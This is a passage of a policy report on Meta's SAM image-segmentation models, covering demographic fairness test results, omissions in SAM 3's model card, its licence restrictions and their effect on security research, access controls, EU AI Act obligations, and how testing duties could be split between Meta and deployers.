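For the fairness test, they measured SAM's masks of about 3,900 people in Open Images, a public dataset, using labels for each person's perceived gender and age. A private dataset supplied the labels for skin tone, on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), so outsiders can't repeat that part. A further test covered 6,500 pieces of clothing. These are some of the mIoU scores in per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

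| Group | One click | Three clicks |
|---|---|---|
| People, feminine | 54.4 ± 1.7 | 90.4 ± 0.6 |
| People, masculine | 55.7 ± 1.7 | 90.1 ± 0.6 |
| People, older | 62.9 ± 6.7 | 92.6 ± 1.3 |
| People, middle-aged | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 90.2 ± 0.5 |
| People, young | 54.2 ± 2.2 | 91.2 ± 0.7 |
| People, skin type 1 | 52.9 ± 2.2 | 91.0 ± 0.9 |
| People, skin type 6 | 56.7 ± 6.3 | 91.2 ± 2.4 |
| Clothing, feminine | 76.3 ± 1.1 | 90.7 ± 0.5 |
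| Clothing, masculine | 81.0 ± 1.2 | 92.3 ± 0.4 |

The one-click scores for people are low in every group, probably because SAM often selects a shirt or an arm instead of the whole person. These scores mostly measure whether SAM selected the right object. The three-click scores better measure how accurately it outlines a person once the clicks have made the target clear.

Mintun and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone. With three clicks, results for the darkest and lightest skin types differ by 0.2 points, and the margin of error is about 2.6 points if the two samples are independent. This rules out a large disadvantage for people with the darkest skin, but not one of two points.

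In the clothing test, SAM was better at outlining the clothes of people who looked masculine, by 4.7 points with one click. With three clicks the gap shrinks to 1.6 points and the confidence intervals still don't overlap, although the researchers describe the gap as closing. They advise users to keep this limitation in mind.

For SAM 2, Ravi and colleagues ran a similar test on videos of people. They found little difference by gender or age with three clicks. The gap was larger with one click, partly because the model sometimes selected a body part or a garment instead of the whole person.

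### What SAM 3's model card leaves out

A model card is a short summary of what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it may fail. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, partly so that developers would report results separately for different groups of people.

Carion and colleagues say SAM 3's card follows that format, but the card gives no results for any group of people. Its "Groups" entry is about the model's vocabulary. The card reports no tests of fairness, attacks, privacy or misuse, and the paper's table of contents lists no section on any of them. Meta may have run such tests privately, but private results don't help a company deciding whether to use the model.

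The card's two-sentence entry on risks and harms advises against using SAM 3 for subjective judgements about people or objects and tells users to evaluate the model's safety for their own use. The next entry reads, "We implore users to use their best judgment." The card gives more detail on environmental impact, with estimates that training used 142,000 to 176,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted 65 to 78 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

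The closest thing to a robustness test in the paper's main results is COCO-O, a benchmark of everyday objects in unusual forms such as sketches, cartoons and paintings. SAM 3's average precision for boxes fell from 56.4 on COCO, the standard version, to 55.7 on COCO-O. The strongest rival with a reported score, LLMDet, fell from 55.6 to 49.8. Carion and colleagues credit SAM 3's good result to its new image encoder. But the score is an average over art styles and other changes, so a car maker can't use it to predict the effect of fog or sensor noise, and the benchmark doesn't test deliberate attacks.

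The older fairness tests are not enough for SAM 3, which can fail in a new way. In the SAM test, the simulated user clicked on a person, so the model only had to draw the outline. With the prompt "person", SAM 3 also has to find everyone in the picture, and it might miss people in some groups more often than in others. If it found 97 per cent of the people in one group and 93 per cent in another, it would miss 30 people in every 1,000 in the first group and 70 in the second. A tester could measure this difference with the same public labels for gender and age that Mintun and colleagues used.

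Words such as "woman", "nurse" or "criminal" need their own tests, because the model can apply them to the wrong people even when every outline is perfect. As a precaution, Carion and colleagues randomly added slurs and other unsafe terms to the training phrases that name objects absent from the image. They did the same with adjectives for qualities that can't be seen, both flattering ("a smart person") and insulting ("a dull person").

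This is a sensible measure, but the description includes no score. A tester could enter a list of slurs, along with misspellings and newer terms that were probably not in the training list, and count how often SAM 3 still selects someone. The test should also include ordinary words for the same groups, since a model could pass the slur test by not recognising those groups at all.

SAM 3's training images raise questions that SA-1B mostly avoided. Many come from MetaCLIP, a curated collection of pictures scraped from the web. Carion and colleagues don't mention licences from photographers or blurring when they describe where the images came from. About 11 million of the 22.4 million entries in their collection of concepts are classed as humans. This makes the absence of a published name test harder to justify, though it doesn't mean SAM 3 trained on 11 million names.

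The paper also includes a card about the people who labelled the data, who worked in the Asia-Pacific region and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Carion and colleagues accept that these labellers don't represent every community that will use the model, and add that a word can mean different things in different regions. This is another reason to test text prompts with people from several regions.

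### What the licence forbids

Meta released SAM and SAM 2 under Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and sell the software for almost any purpose as long as they keep the required notices. It released SAM 3 under its own *SAM License* (2025), which still lets people modify and share the model for free but adds restrictions. Meta had already used very similar terms for DINOv3, an image encoder it released in August 2025.

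Users must obey the law, including privacy and data protection law. They also agree not to use the model for activities covered by ITAR, the US arms-export rules, or for "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls". The examples given are military purposes, nuclear industries, espionage, and the development or use of guns or illegal weapons.

The scope of this ban is unclear. The examples come after the words about trade controls, so a lawyer could argue that it covers only military uses that trade law already prohibits. Or it might cover everything on the list, in which case a nuclear power station might not be allowed to use SAM 3 to look for cracks in its pipes. Either way, the ban is only a contract term. SAM 3's collection of concepts includes about 10,200 entries for military equipment, so Meta did not try to keep such equipment out of its data.

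The licence doesn't mention surveillance, face recognition or sexualised images, so only the law restricts those uses. A shop that wants to track its customers from shelf to shelf, for example, may need their consent in one country but not in another.

Meta also passes the risk to users. It supplies the model "as is" and makes them "solely responsible" for judging whether their use is appropriate. They must also indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if a third party makes a claim over their use of the model. For example, if SAM 3 cuts a worker out of a safety camera's picture and the injured worker sues Meta, Meta could ask the factory using the model to pay. Some courts may not enforce all of these terms, and the warranty disclaimer makes an exception for what the law requires.

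A user who sues Meta for infringement over SAM 3 or its output loses the licence on the day the case begins. A photographer who believes Meta trained the model on her pictures without permission would therefore have to stop using it before suing.

### Could the licence deter security research?

Under another clause, users may not "reverse engineer, decompile or discover the underlying components" of the model, or encourage others to do so. Read broadly, this clause could prohibit some of the tests in this report.

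Computing an attack from the gradients seems fairly safe, because running the published network forwards and backwards doesn't involve decompiling anything. Meta also provides the weights and code, lets people modify them, and expects them to publish research, since it requires them to acknowledge the model in their papers.

It is less clear whether the licence allows membership inference and déjà vu tests, because they are meant to reveal something Meta hasn't disclosed. A researcher could argue that the clause covers only what Meta distributes, which doesn't include the training images, but a university's lawyers might not want to rely on this argument. If Meta decided that a team had broken the terms, it could end the licence, and the team would have to delete the model.

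The two published attacks on SAM 3 show that the clause hasn't stopped all such work. Published papers can't reveal how many projects it did stop. Meta could settle the matter with one sentence that permits good-faith testing of security, privacy and fairness.

Researchers also need a contact for reporting weaknesses, but neither the licence nor the model card gives one. Meta's bug bounty programme pays people who report security flaws, but such programmes are mainly for faults that a programmer can patch. A perturbation that hides every bus in a picture from the model exploits the trained weights, and fixing that weakness may take months of new training.

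Attacks on the original SAM had been public for more than two years when SAM 3 came out, so Meta has had time to consider the problem. SAM 3.1 came out before the attacks on SAM 3, so it can't be a response to them. Its download page describes faster and better tracking but doesn't mention greater resistance to attack.

### A gate with a way round it

To download SAM 3.1, people have to log in to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and agree to give Meta their contact information. Some applicants for SAM 3 have complained online that Meta refused them. These individual claims don't show how often Meta refuses people or why.

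The access form may discourage casual misuse, and it gives Meta a record of who asked for the model, but not of what they do with it. A stalker and a wildlife researcher could fill it in the same way, and under the licence Meta "does not process any information" about how people use the model.

The licence also allows a way round the gate. Anyone who has the model may pass it on, as long as the recipient gets a copy of the licence and accepts the same terms. The recipient doesn't have to give Meta any details. Each published fine-tuned or compressed version can be another source of the weights. Someone whom Meta turned down could look for a copy elsewhere, though a stranger's copy might contain a backdoor.

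The list of contacts could be more useful for safety than the gate. If someone found a serious weakness, Meta could warn everyone who had downloaded the model from its page. The licence doesn't commit Meta to doing this, and a warning wouldn't reach people who got their copy from somebody else.

### Who has duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models" to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. That summary would be valuable for a model trained on scraped images, so it matters whether SAM 3 counts as a general-purpose model.

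The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give two rough criteria. Training must have taken more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

Carion and colleagues report 172,000 hours of training on A100 chips and 86,000 on H200 chips. At full speed, in a number format commonly used for training, an A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second and an H200 about 989 trillion. The most that the chips could have done is therefore

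A100: 172,000 × 3,600 × 312 × 10¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10²³

H200: 86,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.1 × 10²³

or about 5 × 10²³ in total. Training usually achieves only part of a chip's full speed. At 20 to 50 per cent, the total would be between 1.0 and 2.5 × 10²³, so SAM 3 probably passes the first test, perhaps narrowly.

SAM 3 seems to fail the second, because it returns masks, boxes and scores. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Act's own definition depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Counting cells and following cars seem more naturally described as one task, segmentation, applied to different subjects. The guidelines take a similar approach to a model that only transcribes speech, whatever the speech is about. Someone could argue that counting and following are distinct tasks, but SAM 3 is probably not a general-purpose model under the Act.

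The main duties then fall on the companies that build products with the model or use those products. Suppose a software firm uses SAM 3 in a product that monitors warehouse workers and rates their performance, which the Act treats as high-risk. The firm is the "provider" and must make the product accurate, robust and secure. The Act specifically mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The warehouse is the "deployer" and must follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the workers about it. A warehouse that built the product itself would have both sets of duties.

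These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as this one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The National Law Review gives these dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, which could affect some image-editing programs that use SAM.

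The Act and the licence each fill some of the other's gaps. The licence restricts military uses, while the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The licence doesn't mention face recognition, but the Act bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping and limits live identification by the police in public places. Outside the EU, a user may be bound only by the licence and local law.

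The software firm, however, must deal with attacks on a model whose developer has published no attack results. The Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information they will provide, but it exempts most components released under a free and open-source licence. The limits on use in the SAM License make it doubtful that this exemption applies. It is also unclear how such an agreement would work when the supplier's only contact with the firm has been through a download form.

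### Dividing the work of testing

The best argument for making Meta test more is that Meta would only have to do the work once. If 100 companies (an invented number) each spent 40 hours on the same attack test, they would spend 4,000 hours on work that Meta could do in 40 and share with all of them.

The computing cost would be small too. If one attack step takes three times SAM 3's usual 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, because the tester also has to compute gradients, attacking 10,000 images with 100 steps each would take

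10,000 × 100 × 0.09 seconds = 90,000 seconds

or 25 hours. That is about 0.03 per cent of the H200 time that went into training. A thorough study would need many such runs and skilled people to design them, but it would still be cheap compared with the model.

Some tests are also much easier for Meta than for anyone else. It knows which images it trained on, so it can choose a clean comparison set for membership inference. It can also change the training, while a company that fine-tunes SAM 3 usually inherits the encoder's weaknesses.

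Meta's advantage in fixing problems is greatest before release, because a later fix probably wouldn't reach everyone. A corrected model wouldn't replace the copies people have already downloaded, and every company with a fine-tuned version would have to repeat its training.

The case for leaving tests to the deployer is that Meta can't know how people will use the model. Missing one apple in 20 may be fine for estimating a harvest but unacceptable for guiding a robot's blade. Only the deployer knows where the cameras are, whether strangers can upload pictures, and whether someone checks the masks before a machine acts on them. The deployer also chooses the threshold below which the system ignores a detection, which can change how many people the system misses even if the model stays the same.

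This is a good argument for testing by deployers, but a poor one for Meta publishing so little. Many results depend mainly on the weights, and Meta could report those for every release:

- accuracy at several strengths of blur, noise and fog, for clicks, boxes and phrases
- accuracy under a strong attack with a stated budget
- the share of people found in each demographic group
- how often the model matches a name to the right face, and how often to a stranger's
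- how well outsiders can tell which images were in the training data

The deployer would then test its own version on its own pictures, at its own threshold and with the people who will use it. It would also have to test for misuse.

Publishing attack results could help attackers a little, but it would probably help the companies that build on SAM 3 more, because attackers already have the weights and other researchers have published working methods.
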